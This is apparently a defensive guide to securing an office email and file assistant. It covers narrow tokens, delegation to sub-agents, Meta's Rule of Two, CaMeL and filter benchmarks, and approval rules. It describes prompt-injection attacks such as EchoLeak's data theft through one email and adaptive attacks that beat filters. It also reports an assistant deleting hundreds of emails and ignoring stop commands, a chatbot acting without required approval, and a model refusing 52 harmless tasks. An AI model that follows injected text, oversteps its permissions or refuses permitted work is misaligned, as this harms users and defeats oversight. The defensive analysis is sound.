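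ASD's ACSC and its partners go further than DPoP. They recommend a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A bank that runs its own systems could build both, but a firm of 40 people can use only what its mail provider supports.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidance on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that it gives agencies and cloud providers recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. It covers single sign-on, federation (one organisation accepting another's logins) and access through programming interfaces. The guidance is about tokens in general, but in its August post NIST had already recommended the draft to companies deploying agents. The firm could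 use the guidance to question a connector's supplier, for example about how long a token lasts and how soon a revocation takes effect.

### Permissions that nobody checks again

The purchasing agent example in the Five Eyes guidance shows what can happen when an organisation evaluates permissions only at deployment. An attacker needed only a compromised tool to gain the broad access approved at launch. Other agents had come to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and trusted its actions without checking them. The attacker then sent the purchasing agent carefully worded requests, making it a confused deputy, as ASD's ACSC and its partners point out.

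Checking permissions on every request, which the agencies also recommend, would not have helped in this case because the agent had permission to approve payments. Fresh checks help when the permission has changed since the last check, or when a component relies on a saved decision that the current rules wouldn't support, as in the agencies' example about support tickets.

| Control | Effect on the purchasing attack |
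|---|---|
| Check the existing permissions on every request | None, because they already cover payments |
| Review the permissions every three months | Could remove the excess, but only after the next review |
| Give the minor tool its own identity and access | The attacker can't use the agent's credential directly, but can still send it misleading text |
| Issue a credential for one invoice that expires with the job | The attacker can tamper with that invoice and no other |

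The last row contains the agencies' best advice on this subject, which they put in an appendix. They tell developers to replace fixed secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If part of a job needs more access, the agent should get it for that part and lose it right after. They also suggest cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

### What NIST has and has not settled

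NIST began its work on agent identity with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it mainly asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should be fixed or depend on the task, and how organisations should issue and revoke an agent's keys. The comment period ran until 2 April and, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, drew more than 600 formal responses.

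Even a small firm has to decide how long an assistant's identity should last. If 40 employees each make 30 requests a day, giving every task its own identity would create 300,000 identities in a working year, too many for anyone to review. But with one permanent identity, the staff can't cut off a single suspicious task without stopping the assistant for everybody. A reasonable compromise is to give the assistant a permanent identity and each task a separate short-lived token. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) favours unique, short-lived identities for agents, on the grounds that access systems built for people don't suit them.

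The August post was the first in a series. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026), followed on 27 October. NIST had announced that it would cover the principles of identity and authorisation that a durable design for agents needs. Both posts offer design guidance, and neither creates a standard that a supplier could certify its product against.

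The project is still at an early stage, and NIST has yet to decide whether to build a demonstration. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would cover the firm's own assistant but not a client's assistant that writes to the firm.

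Sources disagree somewhat about how much is missing. NIST argues in the August post that existing standards already let organisations issue narrow, short-lived tokens, and that most of the failures are old mistakes. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from an access layer that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". Both can be right, because the standards for a narrow token exist, but the firm can't request one that covers only Ms Okafor's messages if its mail provider doesn't offer it.

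### Connectors and unfinished standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. In its terms, the firm's mail connector is a server and the harness contains a client. The version of the protocol dated 25 November 2025 based its authorisation rules on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated update of OAuth 2.0, and its main requirements for connectors reached over the web were these:

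- the client must name the server for which it wants a token
- the server must reject tokens that the issuer meant for a different service
- the server must not pass the client's token on to another service

The third rule prevents a new kind of confused deputy. If the mail connector forwarded whatever token it received to the file service, that service would accept requests from a program that nobody had given access to files, and would log them under the wrong party. Under the MCP rules, the connector must obtain a separate token for the file service.

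The same version let a client start with few scopes and ask for more when a server refused a request, which suits an assistant that discovers what access it needs as it works. But authorisation was optional in MCP, and the rules didn't apply to connectors running on the user's machine, which normally take their credentials from the local environment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such standards can support permission for a single task or one-time access to sensitive information, but that security depends on how carefully developers implement them. A firm checking an assistant's permissions therefore needs to know more than whether it supports MCP.

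MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that somebody could misuse this feature to obtain a password, which would again mean using a borrowed login. The protocol warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has finished some of the parts an assistant needs. DPoP is one. Another is Rich Authorization Requests, which let an application ask for something as specific as "read this client's folder", where an ordinary scope names only a broad type of access. Other parts were still developing when NIST described them in August:

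| Work | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | A way for programs to prove their identity across different systems |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for a company's login system to vouch for an employee to another application |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original request that stays with it as it passes between services |

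One proposal specific to agents, the 2025 IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would put the agent's identity into the consent request, so that the employee approves a particular agent and the resulting token identifies both the employee and the agent. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, so a supplier that advertises support for one may be describing a format that will change.

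### Fitting permissions to one task

The Forum uses the term "adaptive least privilege" for granting a permission only when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards. The mail and file services don't offer scopes narrow enough for this, so researchers have mostly built the limits into software between the model and its tools. For the question about the lease, such software might enforce this policy:

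- search mail only for "Okafor"
- open files only in Ms Okafor's folder
- send one email, only to her address in the client register
- refuse everything else

If a stranger's message then causes the model to try to forward confidential mail to an outside address, the software blocks the call. It only compares the recipient with the policy, so it doesn't have to detect the injection.

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), provides a language for writing such policies and a program that enforces them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal, for instance whether the assistant carries on or asks the user. Developers can write the rules by hand, or a language model can draft them from the user's request and update them during the task.

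The first version of the Progent paper reported that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But a benchmark's tasks are known in advance, so it is easier to write good policies for them than for the requests employees will make in practice.

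*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) focuses on how to derive the policy and introduces a system called Conseca. Before the assistant starts work, a model receives the request and some context that the developer trusts, such as a list of known addresses. It writes limits for each tool and a reason for each limit, so that a person can review them. Ordinary code then enforces the limits. The model that writes the policy never receives the contents of a stranger's email, so the email can't influence the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on a small set of office tasks, which shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail in a real office.

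MiniScope (Zhu et al., 2025) stays closer to the permissions that services already offer. It works out how tool calls and permissions relate, finds a small set of permissions that covers the calls a task needs, and asks the user to approve them with a prompt like the one a phone shows before an app can use the camera. On test tasks built from ten popular applications, MiniScope took 1% to 6% longer than an ordinary assistant and kept permissions narrower than a method that had a language model choose them.

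MiniScope's approach is the easiest of the three to combine with the firm's existing services, but it inherits their broad scopes. If the smallest Gmail permission for reading a message covers the whole mailbox, MiniScope still exposes 50,000 messages. Progent and Conseca can restrict a search to one client, though a flaw in their enforcement would expose everything the underlying credential can reach. The firm could combine a minimal scope at the mail service with a separate policy for each task, enforced in the harness.

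None of these policies checks whether an allowed action is right. An email that gave Ms Okafor the wrong bank account number, taken from a false invoice, would comply with every rule listed above.

### Who writes the policy

The technical staff could write policies by hand for the firm's five regular tasks in an afternoon, but not for every question an employee might ask. Employees know what they want but are unlikely to write rules about tools and arguments. If the harness asks them to approve a policy every time, they will soon approve without reading. NIST compares this habit to what happens when attackers send login prompts to somebody's phone until the person accepts one.

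That makes a model the most practical author, which seems to conflict with the advice of ASD's ACSC and its partners to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Conseca's separation largely avoids the conflict because the policy is complete before the assistant reads any untrusted text. The difficulty comes when the first policy is too narrow. Suppose the lease is in a folder named "Mill Street" instead of Ms Okafor's folder. The assistant learns this from an email, and the policy has to change before the assistant can open the file. If a model makes that change based on the email, an attacker could influence the policy by sending an email.

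A fixed upper limit on permissions would contain most of this risk. The staff could set the most that any policy may allow, for example no deletion and no recipients outside the client register, and the model couldn't change that limit. Within it, the model could write a narrower policy for each task and tighten it at any time. Widening that policy later would need either a rule written by the staff or a person's approval.

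Policy errors matter even when nobody is attacking. If policies wrongly blocked 5% of the firm's 1,200 daily requests, employees would see 60 failures a day, and somebody would soon loosen the limits for everyone. A developer choosing between such systems should therefore look at how many legitimate tasks fail as well as how many attacks succeed.

### Jobs that repeat

A credential that expires with the task doesn't suit a job that runs every morning before anyone arrives. The Frontier Model Forum recognises this conflict and points out that recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, are a main benefit of these tools. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists the same problem among its use cases as "durable delegated authority".

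The job needs lasting permission, but the assistant doesn't have to hold it. The firm could give the refresh token to a scheduler, a small program that doesn't contain a model or read mail. At 7:00 each morning the scheduler would request a read-only access token, give it to the harness for the summary, and revoke it at 7:10. The assistant would then have access for ten minutes a day. The scheduler's permission could end after 90 days unless the employee renewed it, so that unread summaries would eventually stop.

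The 0.7% overstates the protection. A malicious email that arrives overnight does nothing until the assistant reads it, which happens during those ten minutes, when the token always works. The short window still protects against stolen tokens and stops the assistant from acting later in the day. The read-only scope prevents an injection in that email from sending or deleting mail.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

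Larger assistants divide their work among sub-agents, which are separate model runs with their own instructions and tools. If the firm's assistant used a sub-agent to search files, the simplest design would give it the assistant's own token. The sub-agent could then also send email, even though it only needs to find a lease.

Authority should shrink each time one agent delegates to another. With token exchange, the harness can present the assistant's token and request a new one that covers only file reading, lasts five minutes and names the sub-agent as the actor. The issuer should grant only permissions that the assistant already has and the harness requested. ASD's ACSC and its partners would allow agents to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

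Token exchange can record the delegation chain, with the employee as subject, the sub-agent as current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. However, under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, and services should not base access decisions on them. A service can therefore detect that a request came through three agents but has no standard rule for trusting it less. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry more of that context from one service to the next.

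Revocation also has to reach every agent in the chain. If the employee withdraws consent while the sub-agent is working, the sub-agent's token may remain valid for the rest of its five minutes. That delay is tolerable for a file search, but much less so for a payment.

A sub-agent with a narrow token can still return harmful text. If it can only read files and one of them contains a hidden instruction, it may include that instruction in its answer to the assistant, which can still send email. To limit that risk, the harness has to track where text came from as well as who has which permission.

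Some assistants also work for several people at once, which is another case on South's list. If a partner and a trainee at the firm share a conversation with the assistant, and it uses the partner's access to answer the trainee, the trainee can read files that the file service would have blocked. The safe rule is to use only the permissions that both people have, although the assistant can then do less for the partner in a shared conversation than in a private one.

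## Keeping untrusted text away from private data and outgoing actions

Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens reduce what a hijacked assistant can reach, but a stranger's email can still steer how the assistant uses its remaining access. Developers can also control how the assistant's steps connect, so that text in an email can't determine which file the assistant opens or who receives the answer.

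### What EchoLeak exposed

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and instructions hidden in the email made Copilot leak confidential details.

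*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which could read an employee's mail and every file the employee could open. Copilot put an outsider's email in the same prompt as internal documents. It couldn't send email, but the data got out through its answer, because the app that displayed the answer automatically loaded outside content that the answer pointed to. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the app could load content. The attack got past all three.

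Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, although the only people known to have carried out the attack were the researchers who found the flaw.

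They also say that Copilot now strips the kinds of links and images involved from incoming outside mail, which removes one way for data to leak out. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside mail away from Copilot in some contexts. That breaks up the dangerous combination, but an assistant that ignores outside mail can't summarise a client's message.

An auditor who read only Copilot's list of permissions would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't send data out. The firm should therefore check how its harness displays answers as well as which tools the assistant can call. Showing answers as plain text, without images or clickable outside links, has little downside. The Frontier Model Forum describes a less strict measure, in which the system refuses to fetch any web address that isn't already publicly indexed.

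### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple design rule for avoiding this combination. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

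Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration, but Meta's third property (C) covers changes such as deleting a client's files, as well as external communication. When a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the assistant.

For an email assistant, Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders (dropping A), running it without sensitive data (dropping B), or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C). The table applies the rule to the firm's five tasks.

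| Task | Property to drop | How | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's mail | C | Read-only access, plain-text display | Links and images in the summary |
| List clients still waiting for a reply | C | Metadata only, plain-text display | Nothing |
| Answer a client's question | A | Use only files that staff have checked, and no mail | Anything agreed by email, such as a changed renewal date |
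| Prepare a reply | C | Show it on screen and don't save a draft | The employee has to paste it |
| Find a message in a colleague's mailbox | C | Read-only access | The employee can't have the assistant answer it in the same session |

C (outgoing actions) is usually the one to drop because a mailbox contains both untrusted text and private data. Dropping B (access to private data) suits work that needs no client data, such as looking up a landlord's office hours on the web. The Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode for this, in which the assistant cannot access the user's credentials.

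The third row is the hardest case. If last year's change to Ms Okafor's lease matters, the assistant needs her emails as well as the lease, which gives it all three properties. The firm would then have to let the assistant send the message only to Ms Okafor, or have an employee approve it.

The rule applies to each session, which ends when the harness starts the model with a fresh prompt. If an employee asks for the morning summary and then types "now email Ms Okafor" in the same conversation, the session would combine all three properties, so the harness should start a new session before it enables sending. Saved memory could also carry a stranger's text from Monday's read-only session into Tuesday's, when the assistant can send. The firm should treat any memory the assistant saves after reading outside mail as untrusted input.

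Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in an answer. The company also says that some popular uses don't fit the rule well, especially background jobs that run when nobody is there to approve anything.

### Six ways to separate reading from acting

The Rule of Two covers which combinations to avoid but not how to build an assistant that still does useful work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

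| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing to the model, which never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the wording of an email that was already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each message and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get itself put in the wrong category |
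| Dual model | One model plans and has tools, while another reads outside text and has none | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Corrupt the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, because this pattern protects against injections in the request |

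Map-reduce would suit a question like "Which of this morning's messages need a reply today?" If the harness put 60 messages into one prompt, a single malicious message could make the model leave out all the others. With a separate run for each message, the malicious one could only get itself onto the list. The pattern works less well for summaries, because a summary has to be free text and can carry an instruction to whatever model reads it next.

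In a case study of an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions would need to depend on untrusted text. If so, fixing the plan first makes the assistant only slightly less useful. That holds for the request about the lease, but not for "deal with whatever the landlord's agent is asking for", where the employee wants an outsider's email to determine what the assistant does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a fixed plan doesn't control what a reply contains. If the employee asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, the attacker may still get it to include private information.

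### One email request through CaMeL

The best-known version of "code, then execute" is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

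For "Tell Ms Okafor when her lease is up for renewal", a simplified plan might be:

```
lease   = search_files("Okafor lease")
renewal = quarantined_model("Find the renewal date", lease, Date)
address = client_register("Okafor")
send_email(address, "Your lease is up for renewal on", renewal)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines of the plan before anything opens the lease. The interpreter then runs them in order. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the lease and must return a date. An instruction hidden in the lease might make the quarantined model return the wrong date, but it can't add a fifth line to the plan. The privileged model never sees the lease or the date.

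The interpreter also attaches a record, which CaMeL calls a capability, to each value. The record lists where the value came from and who may read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their records.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| lease | Ms Okafor's client file | The firm's staff and Ms Okafor |
| renewal | The same file, through the quarantined model | The firm's staff and Ms Okafor |
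| address | The client register | The firm's staff |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The firm's policy for sending email might require that the address came from the client register and that the recipient may read the information in the message. The email to Ms Okafor meets both conditions, so the interpreter sends it.

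The records matter more if the employee asks the assistant to reply to the address in Ms Okafor's latest message. The quarantined model then has to get the address from an email, and somebody impersonating her could supply their own address. The plan would run as written and send the date to the wrong person. Fixing the plan in advance protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. CaMeL can stop this message because its records show that the address came from an outside email, which the policy doesn't accept as a source.

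CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a long job might search files and read 50 messages before the interpreter blocks the final email. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible steps and uses a program called a model checker to search the map for rule violations. The firm could require, for example, that an approval step come before every email. If a plan breaks that rule, CaMeLoT describes the violation to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it treats loops in a simplified way.

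### How many tasks still get done

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office accounts. Without the same model's result when it runs without CaMeL, we can't tell whether CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed, or by how much.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, made that comparison on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent hands work to specialised sub-agents. This version has 97 tasks, 40 of which involve email, calendars and files. They found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL leaves a weakness, because one agent can treat text from a website as untrusted but still include it in a message to another agent, which reads the whole message as its user's instructions. Their multi-CaMeL design separates instructions from data whenever one agent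 calls another, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instructions.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
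| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

No attack worked against multi-CaMeL on any model. Every attack that got past the ordinary version used the gap between agents, which a single assistant doesn't have.

How much CaMeL reduces task success depends heavily on the model. CaMeL made GPT-4.1 fail more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do, while Claude Fable 5 lost about 7 percentage points. But Fable 5's figures leave out 52 harmless tasks that it refused to attempt. With those included, it solved 69.1% without CaMeL and 53.6% with it. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5 lost only about 5 points. Stronger models generally lose less under CaMeL's restrictions, but a firm can't predict its own loss from a model's overall ability. If GPT-5.5's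 loss in the table carried over to the firm's 1,200 daily requests, employees would see about 160 more failures a day, or four each.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary assistant that doesn't find the lease under "Okafor" can look for it under "Mill Street", while a CaMeL plan can do that only if the privileged model included that search when it wrote the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw plans continue with the wrong data when a sub-agent couldn't find exactly what it needed and returned something similar. At the firm, the assistant might find Ms Okafor's previous lease and email her its renewal date as if it were the current one.

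These results cover only part of CaMeL, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without data policies like the firm's check on addresses. Adding such policies would block more attacks and probably some legitimate tasks. Ilia Shumailov, a member of the team, also worked on the original CaMeL, but the team still reported large drawbacks.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and defences that only change the prompt, and noted that it generates long programs. Tallam and Miller estimated, from response times for the much older GPT-4, that having the quarantined model read ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest saving plans known to be safe for common requests, which would suit a firm with a few regular tasks. They also suggest giving the quarantined model many items in one prompt. This saves time but lets one malicious email affect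 what the model extracts from the others, a problem the map-reduce pattern avoids.

### What a fixed plan doesn't protect

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If an employee copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model may follow instructions in that paragraph. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious phrases, but this part of the defence would again depend on a filter.

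It also doesn't check whether an answer is true or safe for a person to follow. A summary can repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file to "the finance department", and the employee may follow it. The false supplier's invoice would also get through if the policy allowed the firm to send payment details to that client.

Untrusted text can also affect which planned steps happen. If a plan contains "if the message is urgent, email the partner", anyone who writes an urgent message can trigger that email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and don't count it as a security failure, because the user's request already allowed both outcomes. The firm might still consider it a security failure if one of the outcomes was a payment.

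Other researchers found that the interpreter can miss indirect influence and label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Information can also leak through how many times a program repeats a step or how long it takes. The firm has more reason to worry about its policies than about timing, because someone has to write one for every tool and keep it up to date. That is manageable with three tools but much harder with hundreds.

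### Filters and trained resistance

Most products rely at least partly on filters meant to detect malicious text and on training the model to resist it. Both are easier to add than CaMeL because the assistant can keep planning as it works. But they also need to work against an attacker who changes the attack after it fails.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences in that way. They first used AgentDojo's standard attack, then had a language model rewrite it over six rounds based only on which attempts had succeeded. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to fool, so the results show how much protection comes from the defence itself. The tests covered banking, workplace chat and travel, but not AgentDojo's email tasks.

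| Defence | Type | Tasks solved | Standard attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | Enforced rules for each tool | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
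| ROPE | Enforced rules on where data came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and data records | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had a perfect score until the attack changed, and attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many other published filters. The enforced designs in the table held up because they don't need to recognise an attack, although Progent and ROPE still let some attacks through. ROPE's result also needs some caution because several of the researchers who tested ROPE had helped design it.

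The filters did not always disrupt tasks less, either. PIGuard and ProtectAI removed so much harmless content that GPT-4o-mini's task success rate fell by about 20 percentage points, while Progent lowered it by less than 4. CaMeL lowered it by 40, the most of any defence in the table.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are more dangerous. They compared requests that specify everything with requests that let outside text determine the action, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", where the list is at a web address. With PIGuard in place, the adapted attack worked 17.3% of the time on the first kind and 54.2% on the second, though only 24 test cases were of the second kind. The firm can use this finding without buying anything, by asking employees to write "tell Ms Okafor her renewal date" instead of "deal with Ms Okafor's email".

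Model providers have made progress in training models to resist attacks. The Frontier Model Forum mentions reinforcement learning that rewards models for prioritizing security. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, the same 949 attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. A low attack success rate can also come from a model's lack of ability. Attacks rarely worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model fails at most tasks and may simply have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

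GPT-5.5's perfect result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attacks did not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in a large public competition, adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. Resistance may also come with excessive caution. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, but the researchers suspect it did so because it recognised features of a security benchmark. If so, it might refuse much less in an office.

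### Would enforced limits be enough on their own?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that filters and training can only make attacks harder. They think a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both it and its defences depend on today's language models. They would instead build assistants that can do fewer things but that attackers can't manipulate into doing anything else. The results for PIGuard support this view, since a firm that relied on PIGuard's score against the standard attack would have been badly misled.

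The opposing view is that relying only on enforced limits makes assistants too weak to be worth having. The Forum writes that such controls may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and that developers may add classifiers to them. The best evidence for this view comes from Ma and colleagues' more open-ended tasks, which involve managing code, shopping and everyday errands. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate on these tasks from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE reduced it only to 43.3%, so the loss depends heavily on what the limits restrict.

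The disagreement is partly about what people want assistants to do. A user who says "follow the instructions in John's email" wants outside text to choose the actions, and no system can allow that and also prevent it. Looking up a lease date doesn't require outside text to choose actions, and neither do any of the firm's five regular tasks, so enforced limits should make the assistant less useful to the firm by a smaller margin than the open-ended tests suggest.

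The firm should therefore rely on enforced limits for anything that sends or changes data. A filter is worth adding if it rarely blocks harmless mail, because it can stop some attacks early and alert staff to attempts. A model that resists attacks well also helps, but neither should be the only safeguard between a stranger's email and the send tool.

A firm of 40 people probably can't maintain its own version of CaMeL, but it could get much of the benefit by having its technical staff write the five plans by hand. To answer a client's question, an employee would choose the client from a list and type the question. A model without tools would then read that client's folder and draft an answer, and ordinary code would address the email using the client's entry in the register. The model could still get the date wrong, but it couldn't change the recipient or open another client's folder. For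 any other request, employees would use a read-only assistant that shows its answer on screen, and send any email themselves.

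## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

With hand-written plans, ordinary code controls who receives the assistant's emails, but nobody checks what they contain. The usual remedy is to require an employee's approval before the harness carries out certain actions. The firm has to choose those actions carefully, because employees who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

### Who decides when to ask

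ASD's ACSC and its partners want designers or operators, not the assistant, to decide when an action needs approval. A firm can break this rule without noticing by writing "ask before you delete anything" in the assistant's standing instructions, because the assistant then has to judge each time whether an action needs approval.

Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, became briefly famous in February 2026 when an AI assistant started deleting her email without her approval (Fortune, 2026). According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text.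 Compaction removed her instruction, and the assistant started deleting emails. She sent it "Do not do that" and then "Stop don't do anything", but it kept running commands until she ran to the computer it was on.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the assistant later acknowledged removing hundreds of emails and saved a new rule in its memory about asking first. That rule is also only text, so the harness could lose it in the same way.

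Yue's explanation is compaction, but the weakness exists whatever the cause. An instruction in a prompt makes an action less likely, but not impossible. The harness can drop the instruction, a stranger's email can outweigh it, or the model can misread it. The mail service never receives the instruction, so it can't enforce it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 commercial and open-source systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They point out that plain-language rules in an assistant's instruction file depend on the model's compliance, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

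An enforced approval takes the decision away from the model:

1. The model outputs a call to delete a message.
2. Code in the harness finds deletion on a list that the technical staff wrote, and holds the call.
3. The employee sees the request in a window that the model can't control.
4. The employee's click approves that one call, with those exact details.
5. The code checks that nothing has changed since the click and passes the call to the mail service.

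Compaction can't affect these steps, because neither the list nor the approval is in the prompt. A "yes" typed into the chat shouldn't count as approval, since the model would have to interpret what the employee was agreeing to. If the assistant never needs to delete mail, the firm should withhold that permission.

An assistant may act without approval even when its settings say approval is needed. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes acted without asking, for example to create an email draft. ChatGPT's chat mode asked every time, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no approval settings and could open Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so the firm should try every action on its list and check that the assistant asks for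 approval.

### Sorting the firm's actions

The firm can sort its actions using the agencies' test of potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Suppose one employee's 30 daily requests lead to 120 tool calls. The ratings below are judgements, and another firm might rate the same actions differently.

| Action | Calls a day | Impact of an error | Likelihood of an error | Reversible? | Approval? |
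|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail or files | 84 | Low, if nothing leaves the firm | High | Nothing to reverse | No |
| Show a draft | 20 | Low | Moderate | Yes | No |
| Reply to a known client | 10 | Moderate | Low, if code sets the address | No | At first |
| Send to a new address | 3 | High | Moderate | No | Yes |
| Share a file | 2 | High | Moderate | Only until someone opens it | Yes |
| Delete a message | 1 | High | Low | Until the trash empties | Yes |

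Sending to a new address should require approval because a thief would need to do it too, even though most new addresses belong to real prospective clients. Deletion is less clear, because moving one message to the trash does little harm but moving 300 in a minute could seriously disrupt someone's work. A rule that checks each call separately can't detect this difference, so the code should also count deletions and stop the assistant after perhaps five.

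Replies to known clients are the hardest to classify. The agencies' advice on data leaving the network, read literally, covers all ten. The firm could require approval for each reply at first, then drop the requirement once it has a few months of evidence that the replies are accurate, provided that code still sets the recipient. Replies with attachments should continue to need approval, because an attachment could contain another client's accounts even when the recipient is correct.

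### The cost of asking

At 20 seconds each, 120 approvals would take an employee 40 minutes a day, most of it spent approving searches. Across 40 employees, that is almost 27 hours a day, or more than three people's full-time work. Requiring approval for only the last three kinds of action in the table would reduce each employee's share to six requests, which take two minutes. Adding replies to known clients would bring it to 16 requests and just over five minutes, so even this stricter rule is practical.

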